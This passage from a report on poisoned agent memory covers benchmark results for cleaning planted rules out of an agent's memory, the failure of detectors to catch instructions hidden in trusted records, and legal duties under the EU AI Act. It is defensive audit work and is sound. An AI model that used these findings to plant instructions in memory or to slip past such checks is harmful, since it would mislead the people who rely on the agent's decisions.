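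Clean-up can also destroy good records. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model on 310 cases each. Once a harmful rule had entered memory, the agent received a neutral clean-up request that did not name the rule. On average, it removed or neutralised the rule in 86.3% of cases but kept every honest memory it was supposed to keep in only 62.5%. It did both in 56.1%. Counting only removals would have missed the damage to honest records, which occurred in more than a third of cases.

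No memory system was reliably better than the others. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, the agent OpenClaw made a clean repair 93.3% of the time, while the agent Hermes managed 24.0%. Chen and colleagues ran each case once, and the model that judged the results agreed with human annotators about nine times in ten. Small differences between combinations therefore mean little, but a gap of nearly 70 points is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

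Source labels can guide a clean-up when the records carry them. *memorywire* (2026), which describes a common format for agent memory, compared seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and rewarded removing the bad entries, keeping the good ones and preventing the bad ones from returning. Purging entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. None of the automatic methods that preserved honest entries could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise genuine record from a trusted source, so the paper's tool sends such records to a person.

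If a one-sided selection of true cases misled the software, the desk can keep those cases and add others that point the other way. The decisions already made need a separate review. The desk can still pay a guest it wrongly refused, but recovering a refund from a guest who told the truth is harder and arguably unfair. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends deciding, before an agent starts work, which kinds of action the organisation can reverse, which it can only compensate for and which need stronger checks beforehand.

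### Privacy and the cost of review

A log that supports all these audits holds a lot of personal information, including why one guest was in hospital. *When Agents Act Unwatched* suggests setting retention periods by type of action, limiting access by role, and keeping particular records for longer once a dispute begins. But a slow manipulation may outlast a short retention period. As a compromise, the desk could delete the text of old requests but keep coded links between decisions and precedents. It could then still trace an error forward, but could no longer rerun the old requests.

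Deletion requests from guests conflict with keeping every old version for audit. If a guest has a right to erasure, the desk must also remove their story from any summary built on it, which again requires a record of which stories went into each summary.

The supervisor's time probably limits auditing more than computing does. Suppose one record in a thousand is part of an attack, and a desk runs a detector over all 100,000 of its records. Even if the detector catches every bad record and wrongly flags only 3% of the honest ones, it produces 100 correct alarms and 2,997 false ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes more than 500 hours. It makes more sense to start with confirmed mistakes and the precedents that affect the most current requests. Also reviewing a small random sample would give the desk some chance of catching errors that no customer has a reason to report.

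### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations where the system may pose a risk and help monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't expressly require a log of retrieved precedents. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short to trace a slow manipulation.

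Article 15 requires developers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It also requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to both manipulation of the training data (poisoning) and inputs designed to make the model err.

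It is unclear how these rules apply to a case store. When a system writes its own store, its old decisions feed into new ones, which is a feedback loop in the ordinary sense. But the model never changes, so a developer might argue that the system doesn't continue to learn. Precedents also aren't training data in the usual sense, and a guest who files a true complaint is using the desk as intended.

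A desk that refunds holiday bookings is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a similar system that decided on public benefits or assessed people's creditworthiness generally would. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.
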